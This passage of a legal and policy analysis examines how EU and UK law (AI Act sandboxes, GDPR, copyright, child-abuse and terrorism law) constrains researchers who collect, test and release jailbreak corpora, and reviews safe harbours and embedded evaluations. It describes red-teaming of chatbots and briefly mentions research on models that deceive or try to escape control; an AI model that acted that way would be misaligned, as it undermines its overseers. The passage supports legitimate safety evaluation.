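Article 58 also encourages authorities to involve research laboratories and individual researchers. A university or non-profit would therefore most likely take part as a partner that tests someone else's system. The work could be useful, but the developer would choose the system and the authority would have to agree to the plan.

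### Reusing personal data in a sandbox

Article 59 lets sandbox participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose. This could help a start-up that wants to develop a product with a university's jailbreak corpus, a use the GDPR's research rules don't normally cover.

The European Commission's *Article 59*, a consolidated text with the 2026 amendments, contains a long list of conditions, all of which a project must meet. Three of them would exclude most jailbreak projects:

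1. The system must protect a substantial public interest in an area such as public safety, health, the environment, energy, transport or public services.
2. The data must be necessary to meet one of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymous or synthetic data must be unable to do the job.
3. Participants must delete the personal data when they leave the sandbox or when the storage period ends, and can't share any personal data created there.

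A general jailbreak filter fails the second condition because it isn't a high-risk system and so has no such requirement to meet. The article also doesn't make it lawful to use posts that a team scraped unlawfully.

A more promising project would be a chatbot that helps a city decide who qualifies for public benefits. This is a high-risk use, so the Act requires the chatbot to resist attempts to manipulate it. The developer could argue that it needs real jailbreaks to test this, but it would have to show that invented prompts, or real ones without personal data, wouldn't work as well. It would also have to keep the jailbreak posts in an isolated environment, control who can see them and log their use. The GDPR's other duties would still apply.

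If the test produced replies containing personal data, the developer couldn't share those replies with other evaluators. A developer might therefore rely on Article 59 to test one product's safety, but can't use it to build a lasting, shared corpus.

### Testing in real-world conditions

Article 60 lets providers and prospective providers test high-risk systems outside a laboratory before release, without joining a sandbox. They need a testing plan and approval from the national authority, which counts as given if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for the same length of time. Under Article 61, test subjects must first give informed consent, and they can withdraw it at any time without giving a reason.

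This consent wouldn't cover people whose data is in a jailbreak corpus. Someone who agrees to try out a new benefits chatbot doesn't authorise the developer to use a stranger's forum posts. Jailbreaking a released chatbot also isn't real-world testing in this sense, since the evaluator isn't preparing its own system for the market.

| Builder | Sandbox | Reuse of posts under Article 59 | Real-world testing |
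|---|---|---|---|
| Public university | For a system it plans to release, or as a partner | Only in a high-risk, public-interest project | Only for a high-risk system it is developing |
| Non-profit evaluator | Mainly as a partner, since it tests other companies' products | Only as part of a developer's qualifying project | Could advise a developer, but not use the scheme to test chatbots |
| Start-up | Yes, for a new filter or chatbot | Unlikely for a general filter | Only if its own product is high-risk |

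The start-up gains the most, but only as a developer. None of the three can use these schemes just to build a corpus and run it on commercial chatbots.

### Which sandboxes exist

Member states originally had to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites an August 2025 count in which Spain had the only working sandbox under the Act. Five countries were setting theirs up, four had announced plans and 16 had said nothing. That count is now more than a year old. The Spanish sandbox opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and that December the authority published guidelines based on the experience.

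Germany has been more cautious. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* describes the agency's part in a European pilot called EUSAiR and a separate pilot project that simulates a sandbox. A simulation may help officials prepare, but evaluators shouldn't assume it gives them the legal protection of a real sandbox.

The omnibus also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox. It is open only to systems the Office supervises, and smaller companies get priority. A filter that a start-up builds on another company's model would usually not be one of those systems, so the priority may help few of the small firms that work on jailbreaks.

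### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The omnibus also added Article 4a, on personal data. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use special-category data, such as data on religion, to detect and correct bias. Article 4a extends this to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

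Testing whether a chatbot resists jailbreaks isn't bias detection, but Article 4a could apply to a study of whether the same jailbreak works more often when the prompt concerns one religious group than another. The evaluator would have to show that the study strictly needs real people's sensitive data and that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, though invented people would usually work just as well.

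Article 4a also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties. An evaluator who sends a prompt to ChatGPT passes the data in it to OpenAI, so Article 4a seems usable only for testing models that run on the evaluator's own computers. The evaluator must delete the data after correcting the bias or when the storage period ends, whichever comes first.

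## Releasing a corpus

The invented team wants to share its data with other evaluators. Even if it had good grounds for collecting every post, it needs separate grounds for sharing the posts. Under the GDPR, disclosure is a further use of personal data, and the main copyright exceptions cover copying but not publication. Holding or sharing some records may also be a crime, whatever the purpose of the research.

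### Disclosure under the GDPR

Sending the corpus to one laboratory and posting it on a public website both disclose personal data. Under the EDPB's draft research guidelines, the presumption that research is compatible with the purpose the data was first collected for also covers data given to another organisation for its own research.

This rule is poorly suited to a public download, because the team can't know whether the people who download the corpus are doing research. They might be employers, or AI companies looking for users to suspend. A team that relies on legitimate interest has to weigh the effects of all these uses on the people who wrote the posts. It also has to show that public release is necessary, which is difficult if sharing the data with twenty laboratories would bring most of the scientific benefit.

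If the recipient can do its work without identifying anyone, the EDPB wants the sender to anonymise the data first. A laboratory needs only scores to compare the three chatbots' refusal rates, but it needs the wording of the jailbreaks to rerun them. If the recipient gets coded data, the contract should ensure that people can still exercise their rights. Somebody who objects will know their username but not their code, so the team that holds the list linking the two has to find their rows and tell the recipient to delete them.

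Article 85 of the GDPR requires member states to provide exemptions for academic expression where needed to protect free speech. Such an exemption may help a researcher who quotes a few posts in a paper, but it is much less likely to cover a downloadable file of 12,000 posts, most of which the researcher never discusses.

### Recipients outside Europe

Extra rules apply when personal data leave the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Oh and colleagues explain that the simplest route is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission accepts that a country's protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's. Otherwise, the sender normally needs a safeguard such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. Exceptions based on explicit consent or the public interest are meant for occasional transfers, not a regular data-sharing programme.

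The UK has an adequacy decision. The US decision covers only organisations that have joined the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. Most American universities can't join, because the framework is open only to organisations regulated by either of two federal agencies, so a European team would usually need to sign the standard clauses with them. Dziemian and colleagues gave their full contest data to government institutes in both countries. A European university that did the same with personal data would need a separate arrangement for the American institute.

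It is less clear when publishing on a public website counts as a transfer. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church worker had put information about colleagues on a web page. The Court of Justice held that this wasn't a transfer to other countries, even though people there could read the page, because the hosting company was in the EU. The ruling predates the GDPR, and it doesn't help a team that uploads a corpus to an American host, since the host itself receives the data.

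The EDPB expects researchers to inform data subjects about unexpected new partners outside the European Economic Area (EEA). A team can avoid sending a second notice by describing the likely recipients, including those outside the EEA, in its original one.

### Taking data back

If the team has made personal data public and must later erase it, Article 17(2) of the GDPR requires the team to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about the erasure request. This is easier when the recipients are approved laboratories, because the team can't email people who downloaded the file without registering.

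Reddit's experience with Pushshift, a service that archived its posts, suggests that a takedown may achieve little. Oh and colleagues report that after Reddit acted against Pushshift, huge archives continued to circulate as torrents, which users download from one another instead of from a central site. Someone whose post is in those archives has no obvious person to ask to remove it.

The social network Bluesky lets anyone collect its public posts. In November 2024 an employee of Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, published a million of these posts there and withdrew the dataset within days after users objected. Other people then uploaded larger collections. In a public complaint titled *Legal issue(s)*, the user GuillaumeBHF asked for the removal of a dataset of two million posts, arguing that the GDPR always requires consent.

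That argument overstates the law, since legitimate interest can also justify collecting posts. The replies aren't much more accurate. One asserts that the GDPR protects EU citizens' data everywhere, but citizenship is irrelevant, and whether the GDPR applies to an organisation outside the EU depends largely on whether it offers services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. The complaint is still useful evidence of what users expect. Bluesky's posts were open by design, yet some users felt that a downloadable dataset was a different matter. People who post jailbreaks on a forum that bars crawlers have a stronger reason to feel that way.

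### Publishing other people's words

Public access to the invented forum doesn't give the team a right to republish its posts. In *Renckhoff* (2018), a pupil copied a photograph from a travel website into a presentation, which the school put online. The Court of Justice held that the school's posting needed the photographer's permission, even though the picture was freely available on the travel site.

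Article 3 of the Copyright Directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining and keep the copies, but gives them no right to make those copies available to the public. Oh and colleagues conclude that the first LAION judgment left researchers without clear grounds for redistributing material they had lawfully collected. Hogan Lovells reports that the Hamburg appeal court treated publication as part of the research. However, LAION had published only links, and linking to a work that its owner has put freely online normally needs no permission, unlike republishing the work itself.

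Copyright is unlikely to protect short, banal requests, so the difficulty is mainly with long, original scripts. Section 60d of the German Copyright Act partly addresses this. It lets non-commercial researchers make their text and data mining copies available to a specifically limited group for joint research, and to individual outsiders who check the quality of the research. Access must end when the joint research or the check is over.

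A German university could therefore share long scripts with named project partners and let a peer reviewer see them. An archive that accepts applications from any qualified evaluator fits the section poorly, because most applicants would be working on their own projects. A start-up doing commercial research can't rely on the section.

The quotation exception suits a paper better than a dataset. EU law lets member states permit quotation for purposes such as criticism or review, and in *Pelham* (2019) the Court of Justice required the person quoting to enter into some kind of dialogue with the work. A paper that explains why a script deceived a chatbot does this, but a file of scripts without commentary doesn't. The exception also covers only works already lawfully available to the public, and posts on a closed chat server may not qualify.

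Copyright law requires a researcher who quotes a script to name its author where possible, but the GDPR is a good reason to leave out the username. Asking the author how they want to be credited resolves this conflict. If the author doesn't reply, the researcher can describe the script without quoting it.

Terms of service may forbid redistribution even of prompts that have no copyright, and the research exception doesn't override such a clause.

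### Material that may be illegal to hold

Researchers have little legal protection when they handle child sexual abuse material. A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalise acquiring, possessing or distributing it "without right". Under the directive's recitals, states may create a defence for scientific and similar purposes, so an evaluator has to check whether its own state has one and who can use it.

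In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material through links in LAION-5B, the dataset in the Hamburg litigation. Outside experts validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. The researchers worked with child-protection charities and reported the links to law enforcement (Fortune, 2023). LAION withdrew the dataset. The Hamburg courts later approved LAION's copying, but only under copyright law.

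In *Releasing Re-LAION-5B*, LAION (2024) explains how it cleaned the data. The Internet Watch Foundation in the UK and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection gave it 16.2 million hashes, which are digital fingerprints of known images and links. LAION compared these hashes and Stanford's with ones it had computed earlier, and removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported for possibly exposing private information about children, although it could confirm only some of those reports.

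The figure of 2,236 is an upper bound only on links to suspected abuse material that LAION's partners already knew about. LAION calls it an upper bound because many of the links were probably dead, but a list of hashes can't identify an image that nobody has catalogued. LAION's original filters had also missed the 2,236 links.

LAION released the cleaned version in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and text. It urged people with old copies to compare them with the new version and delete any entries missing from it, but couldn't force them to. The missing entries include tens of millions of harmless links, so the comparison doesn't reveal which few were suspect.

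LAION also complained that it had heard about the findings from a journalist only a day before the report came out. Anyone who releases a corpus should therefore publish an address for urgent reports and make sure somebody reads them.

A corpus without images can still contain illegal material. In the UK it is an offence to possess an item containing advice or guidance about sexually abusing children, and a UK Government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the item can be a document. Germany has had a similar offence since 2021. A chatbot's written reply could fall within these laws. The team might have saved it automatically among 30,000 others, and image hashes cannot be used to find new text.

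The team should leave such tests to people with legal authority to run them, and remove images and links from forum posts before storing them. If the team still finds suspected material, it should stop copying the material and get legal advice on how to report it. Sending the file to a colleague for a second opinion could be an offence.

### New British rules on testing

British evaluators may get a legal route to testing for this material. In November 2025, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that companies were "legally blocked" from testing whether AI could produce it, or faced significant legal risk. The same applied to extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Hanson wanted the new rules to cover text too, such as advice on grooming techniques.

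Parliament has since passed the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, and its provisions on testing came into force on 29 June. They let the Secretary of State create a defence through regulations, which both Houses must approve. The defence would cover only people whom the Secretary of State has authorised, and the provisions protect no one until the regulations are in force.

The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum* gives some idea of the likely regime. The Secretary of State could authorise officials or outside organisations, attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw authorisation. Breaking a condition could be a crime punishable by a fine. Strict control makes sense for material this harmful, but a small non-profit may struggle to get authorised, especially if the fees are high.

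The defence is for testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material. Publishing the output is a separate act, so an authorised tester should expect to release only the test results.

EU law has no equivalent licensing scheme. The AI omnibus does not rule out red-teaming against abuse material where national law already provides a defence, but it does not create a defence itself.

### Terrorist content

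The law on terrorist content is less restrictive for researchers. In the UK, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is an offence unless the person has a reasonable excuse, and the statute lists academic research as one. Distributing a terrorist publication is a separate offence, so an excuse for keeping a document doesn't necessarily cover sharing it. The new testing defence doesn't currently apply to terrorism offences.

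Under a 2021 EU regulation, websites must remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. The regulation excludes material shared publicly for research, or to prevent or counter terrorism, but authorities look beyond the stated purpose to the real one. National criminal law still applies.

A chatbot's instructions for making a bomb aren't automatically terrorist content. But an evaluator has little reason to publish them, because a score recording that the chatbot complied supports the same conclusion.

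### Ways to release a corpus

| Method | Legal exposure | Reproducibility | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full public release | Highest | High at first | Highest |
| Post identifiers only | Lower for copyright, but still personal data | Falls as users delete posts | Moderate, since others can fetch the posts |
| Paraphrase | Low if it hides the author and uses new wording | Poor for exact tests | Low if the jailbreak no longer works |
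| Synthetic prompts | Low | High for those prompts, uncertain for real ones | Depends on whether they work |
| Gated release | Moderate, because recipients still get copies | High for approved users | Moderate, because copies can leak |
| Secure remote analysis | Fairly low | High for approved users | Low |
| Scores alone | Lowest | Poor | Lowest |

Publishing only post identifiers lets other researchers retrieve the posts from the platform, under its rules. If a user deletes a post, nobody can retrieve it this way. This is good for the user, but two evaluators who rebuild the corpus a year apart will get different sets of prompts. The identifiers remain personal data if they lead to an account. Identifiers for posts on a closed chat server are useful only to people with access to that server.

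Oh and colleagues suggest paraphrasing posts or replacing them with synthetic data. Both methods work well for research on a topic or an attitude, but a jailbreak may depend on its exact wording. Paraphrasing may stop it from working, which makes it safe to publish but useless for a retest. A paraphrase that still works may be a good benchmark prompt, provided that the team tests it again and reports the new result separately.

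Gating varies in practice. LAION asks for an affiliation and agreement to use the cleaned dataset for research. *sharetrawl* offers manual approval and removal on request, which protect people better. A gated release should at least forbid onward sharing and require users to delete records when the team asks. These conditions don't replace copyright permission, since every approved user still receives a copy.

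In one of the EDPB's examples of secure remote analysis, an education agency gives approved researchers access to coded pupil records. The researchers can't download the records, but they can download aggregated results that contain no personal data. A jailbreak archive could work the same way for models that run inside the secure system. Testing ChatGPT is harder, because the system would have to disclose the prompts to OpenAI. The archive's operator could run approved tests for outside researchers and return only the scores, but it would then have to do much of their work.

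Releasing only the scores protects people best, but outsiders then can't check whether replies scored as refusals really were refusals. The team can let an independent auditor read a sample of the replies. It should also avoid publishing scores for individual users, since someone who knows the forum may recognise its most active jailbreaker.

What a team can release also depends on what it told people at the start. The organisers of LLMail-Inject had warned entrants about publication. Shen and colleagues released prompts that some posters had asked others not to spread, and the researchers' promise not to identify anyone doesn't bind people who download the corpus.

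Full release can also make a corpus less reliable for later testing. Once prompts are public, a developer can train a model to refuse those exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness, and later scores will overstate the model's safety. An evaluator can publish half of its prompts and keep the rest for future tests.

A team that has trained a jailbreak filter might publish the filter instead of the corpus. According to Oh and colleagues, a model can retain personal data from its training. They suggest publishing the model's design and training procedure if releasing its weights is too risky. A filter that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" can't reproduce a post, but an attacker may still be able to work out that a particular post was in the training data.

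### What the three builders could release

The table covers records from the open forum and the team's own tests. It applies if the team is not bound by any terms that forbid releasing these records and the non-profit does non-commercial research.

| Record | Public university | Non-profit evaluator | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short generic prompt, no author | Publish, unless a search leads to one poster | Same | Same |
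| Long original script, no author | Publish with the author's permission; otherwise share only as national law allows | Same | Get permission or write a new prompt |
| Prompt with username and timestamp | Remove both before publishing; share codes only with research partners | Same | Remove both before publishing |
| Prompt naming a politician | Publish with an invented name; allow secure access to the original if a study needs it | Same, if it has an Article 9 exception | Publish with an invented name |
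| Chat log mentioning an illness | Secure access only, if national research law allows it | Same, if that law covers private bodies | Don't release without explicit consent |
| Reply inventing facts about a real person | Publish the score and withhold the reply | Same | Same |
| Other chatbot replies | Publish harmless ones; restrict dangerous ones | Same | Same |
| Suspected child sexual abuse material | Don't release | Don't release | Don't release |

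To anonymise a prompt about a politician, the team has to change the name and any other details that identify the politician, such as an office or a recent scandal. It also has to remove any wording that leads back to the person who posted the prompt. It should then rerun the edited prompt, because a chatbot may respond differently to a request about an invented politician.

If a chat log mentions a parent's illness, the user's consent doesn't cover the parent's health data. For most studies, a start-up would do better to write a similar conversation about invented people.

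The team should not release posts from the closed chat server unless the people who wrote them agree, no matter who built the corpus. The server's terms may also require the operator's consent for some uses.

The start-up has fewer options than the university for releasing original scripts, health data, coded posts and prompts naming politicians. It can still publish short prompts, rewritten prompts and scores on much the same terms. Selling access to the corpus would be riskier than giving it away, because the start-up could no longer assume that the GDPR's research rules apply.

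All three builders can release more by asking the posters for permission. They may have to notify many posters about the collection anyway, and the same message can ask for consent to publish their personal data and a licence to publish their text. The two requests should be separate, since someone may be happy to share a script but not the username they posted it under.

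## Evidence on whether these laws hinder independent evaluation

The hypothetical team can't publish its whole corpus and risks losing its accounts with the AI companies whose chatbots it tests, but this example doesn't show how much independent evaluation suffers in practice. The rules might stop very little useful research, or they might deter people from legal projects.

These laws could hinder evaluators by blocking their access, delaying their work, deterring those who fear liability, or reducing what they share, and each effect would leave different evidence.

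| Form of hindrance | In the invented study | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked access | An AI company closes the team's account | Records of refusals and suspensions, with reasons |
| Delay | Lawyers take four months to approve the collection | Project timelines from countries with different rules |
| Deterrence | The team never starts, because a member fears a lawsuit | A survey that includes people who dropped or avoided such projects |
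| Less sharing | The team publishes scores and keeps the prompts | A comparison of what teams collected and released, with their reasons |

Deterrence is the hardest effect to detect, because a study that never began leaves no paper, dataset or court file. It can also be hard to tell whether the law caused the problem. Dziemian and colleagues withheld most of their contest data because of the danger of misuse, but that decision could be mistaken for legal caution.

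### What researchers reported in 2024

Longpre and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence, but they studied AI companies' rules, not European statutes. They compared the published policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere, recording what access researchers could get, whether each company offered a safe harbour for good-faith researchers, and how it enforced its usage policy. This evidence is now mainly of historical interest, since the systems covered included GPT-4 and Claude 2.

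Only Google and Inflection gave users any reasons for enforcement decisions. Longpre and colleagues found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney, but not at the other four companies. Stanford HAI describes the companies' practices as "inconsistent, opaque, and burdensome".

Some companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft of the paper, but it remained unclear which activities this protected.

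There is fairly direct evidence that AI companies have blocked researchers' access. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, with Midjourney doing so most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the one case they describe, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's access without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and it banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open new accounts. However, Longpre and colleagues also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

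Their evidence on the other forms of hindrance comes from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues. Many researchers waited to see what happened to others before starting similar work. Some access programmes never told applicants they had been rejected. People unsure what they could publish sometimes showed their findings only to close contacts. Researchers also had an incentive to study milder attacks, because serious ones seemed more likely to cause trouble. These accounts are believable, but they don't show how many projects changed or how long the delays lasted.

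Longpre and colleagues call this sample imperfect because it leaves out people who had decided not to do safety research or had no access to the companies' models. Their absence would tend to understate deterrence. But the participants were campaigning for safe harbours, and people who have had trouble with a company may be more likely to join such a campaign.

In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter and concludes that companies' terms suppress research, but it relies on earlier work for that finding. The letter is good evidence that many people in the field were worried, but it doesn't show how many studies were abandoned.

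Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 Ars Technica article in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social media platform X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. A similar survey of people who evaluate chatbots in Europe would be useful, particularly if it asked whether they feared the AI company, the forum, the people who wrote the posts or a regulator.

### The enforcement record in Europe

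A brief search turned up no data protection fine, lawsuit or prosecution in Europe against anyone for building or publishing a jailbreak corpus. A longer search, in more languages, might find one.

Even if a thorough search also found no cases, that wouldn't show that such corpora are safe to build. Data protection authorities often act on complaints, and people can't complain about a corpus they have never heard of. Authorities may also settle complaints without publishing anything. The absence of cases wouldn't show that the law deters researchers, either. There might be no cases because teams are too frightened to build corpora, but it might also be because teams are complying with the law or regulators have more urgent work.

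Public pressure can also end a dataset's release without a legal case, as users' protests did with the million-post Bluesky dataset. That withdrawal would not appear in court files or records of fines. But the protest did little to reduce sharing. 404 Media reported that one of the datasets that followed held almost 300 million posts.

The nearest precedent is a Belgian case involving EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit that studies disinformation. In August 2018 it published an analysis of Twitter activity during the Benalla affair, a French political scandal. Belgium's Autorité de Protection des Données and its French counterpart both received complaints, according to the Belgian authority's *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022). ComplyCloud, a compliance company, puts the number at more than 240.

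The study used data from 55,000 Twitter accounts, according to Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines. It classified more than 3,300 of them as political, according to Conformally's summary of the case. The raw data then went online without pseudonymisation and included information about people's religious beliefs and ethnic origin. The Belgian authority noted that this political profiling could expose people to discrimination or discredit them.

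In January 2022 the authority fined the organisation €2,700. The provisions cited in the case include legal basis, special-category data, notice, security and impact assessments, so the case concerned much more than a few visible usernames. Enforcement Tracker lists a separate €1,200 fine for a researcher who worked at the organisation.

ComplyCloud explains that the spreadsheet of tweets went online because people had challenged the study's integrity. Jailbreak researchers could easily face similar pressure to publish their prompts and the chatbot's replies if outsiders doubt their claim that it is unsafe. The case suggests that evaluators should prepare a safer way to support their claims in advance, such as letting an independent auditor inspect the data.

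The fines were small, but the case lasted more than three years after publication, and the legal work may well have cost more than the fines. A university with its own lawyers could probably cope with that, but a three-person non-profit, or an employee facing a personal fine, could have good reason to choose another subject.

The Belgian case has limits as a precedent, because sorting named people by their politics is much more intrusive than recording that an account posted a jailbreak. An evaluator who removes usernames, filters out sensitive posts and restricts access would also avoid the worst features of that case.

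### How strong is the case against European law?

There are good reasons to think that European law discourages some evaluators, even without a count of abandoned projects. It is unclear whether copyright law's mining exceptions cover running collected prompts on a chatbot, and the data omnibus wouldn't settle this. A team may also need advice on GDPR exceptions in several countries, and start-ups and hobbyists have fewer rights than universities that run the same tests.

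European teams such as Shen and colleagues have published jailbreak corpora, so the law doesn't make this research impossible. But published corpora come only from teams that went ahead, so they don't show whether the law deterred others. Shen and colleagues' corpus also includes prompts from closed Discord servers, which a more cautious team might have left out, so it may be better evidence of weak enforcement than of permissive law.

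A second objection is that researchers in the United States face many of the same obstacles. The companies' terms apply there too, and Longpre and colleagues devote much of their legal analysis to American laws on computer access and bypassing copyright protection. They mention that OpenAI tried to get the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the US Copyright Office recognised a gap in protection for AI research but did not grant an exemption.

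This reply is strong for testing. If an evaluator in Boston loses a ChatGPT account for the same reason as one in Berlin, European law didn't cause the problem. The reply is much weaker for collecting and releasing data, because the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. A fair comparison would also have to count the advantages of European law, such as the rule that stops websites from using contracts to prevent universities from mining data for research.

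Researchers can often use synthetic prompts instead of scraped ones. Many of the discoveries that Longpre and colleagues attribute to outside researchers came from attacks those researchers had designed themselves, such as those using persuasion or less widely spoken languages. That work didn't require scraping forum posts, so GDPR and copyright problems with scraping wouldn't have stopped it, though companies' terms still could have.

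Synthetic prompts are a poor substitute for real ones if the aim is to learn which jailbreaks people are using now. They may also make comparisons between chatbots misleading if one company has trained its model against the techniques researchers tend to write about. An evaluator could check this by testing the same chatbots with a synthetic set and a small, lawfully collected set of real prompts. If the chatbots ranked in the same order on both sets, there would be less reason to collect thousands of real posts.

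Finally, the people whose posts researchers collect also have rights. The Belgian study shows why these rights matter, because publishing the tweets linked identifiable people to political views and religious beliefs. A law that protects people from this is meant to make some research harder. That justifies removing names and limiting access, but not a rule so unclear that a team gives up a harmless project, or one that treats two teams differently when they protect people equally well.

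The argument that law hinders evaluation is therefore most convincing for small teams that work outside universities and need recent, real prompts, and weakest for universities that write their own prompts. AI companies' rules can still prevent testing in both cases.

### Safe harbours from developers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies make two promises to researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, and would waive any terms that forbade their work. Under a technical safe harbour, it would make reasonable efforts not to penalise their accounts and would restore any it had suspended by mistake. Researchers would have to respect privacy, avoid disrupting the service, report flaws promptly and then keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

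AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide which researchers are acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, an independent reviewer could hear appeals after a company suspends a researcher's account. Advance approval gives researchers more certainty, but a hobbyist without contacts might never get it. An appeals process is open to more people, but a successful appeal may come too late to save the study if the company has already replaced the model.

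*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise recommends protection from lawsuits and suspensions, on conditions that a reviewer could check afterwards. It points out that companies could promise most of this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with security researchers, launched a standard promise of this kind. SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026) reports that organisations adopting it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not take legal action and grant limited exemptions from their terms. They also agree to support researchers if somebody else brings a claim over authorised work.

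The HackerOne promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. It could protect the hypothetical team's tests of a chatbot if the chatbot's developer adopted it. Neither this promise nor the safe harbour in the EU's Code of Practice would bind the forum's owner or the posters. The Code's safe harbour is also of little use to an uninvited evaluator.

### Protection by statute

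A company's promise not to sue doesn't prevent a prosecutor from bringing charges. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend that governments give clear guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for testing whether models produce illegal content. They think a guarantee against prosecution may require a statute.

Belgium's legal protection for people who look for security flaws without permission has counterparts in other EU countries, though they work in different ways:

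- **Portugal** added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025 for people who act only to find and disclose vulnerabilities, under strict conditions.
- **The Netherlands** relies mainly on prosecution policy. Prosecutors consider whether the researcher served a public interest, acted proportionately and had a less intrusive option.
- **France** lets its cybersecurity agency keep a good-faith reporter's identity confidential and spares the agency its usual duty to inform prosecutors. This doesn't make the original access legal.

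The Belgian and Portuguese approaches give researchers more certainty before they start than one that depends on a prosecutor's discretion. But all four approaches concern security flaws in computer systems, so they are a poor fit for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. None of them requires an AI company to keep an evaluator's account open.

An EU statute could go further by making terms unenforceable when they forbid good-faith safety testing, as the Copyright Directive does for terms that forbid text and data mining for research. The rule would help most if it depended on how testers behave, so that hobbyists and start-ups could use it too. It would also have to limit suspensions, because a company that can't enforce a term in court could still close the tester's account.

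A legal safe harbour for evaluators who attack chatbots would need someone to decide quickly whether an evaluator was acting in good faith. It also shouldn't remove the rights of people whose posts are in a corpus. Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so the safe harbour shouldn't let researchers publish a stranger's medical history.

### Access by agreement

Some evaluators avoid the companies' ordinary terms by negotiating their own. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace.

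Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. It can, however, require METR to remove certain sensitive information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk in an early result, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

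METR had a right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it described most of the missing evidence in general terms. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check much of the evidence.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a comparable programme in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one pilot. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides any request for more access. It can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused, and the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce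 takes no payment from OpenAI.

Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and the organisation says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits on its work.

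In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said OpenAI's new safety programme offered less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

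These agreements give evaluators evidence that no jailbreak corpus could provide, such as a model's unedited reasoning and records of its training. They are less useful for learning how ordinary users get around a released chatbot's safeguards. Transluce and Apollo are studying other problems, including deception and attempts to escape control.

An agreement can include its own safe harbour, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests limiting it to work within the agreed scope. An embedded evaluator who noticed an unrelated weakness would then have to ask for a wider scope or risk losing protection. The safe harbour would not protect anyone without an agreement.

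| Remedy | Who controls publication | What an uninvited evaluator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer safe harbour | The evaluator, after a disclosure period | Protection at companies that haven't adopted one, and from claims by forums or posters |
| National law on security research | Usually the evaluator, subject to reporting rules | Clear cover for jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text |
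| EU statute for safety testing | Depends on the law | Everything, until the EU passes one |
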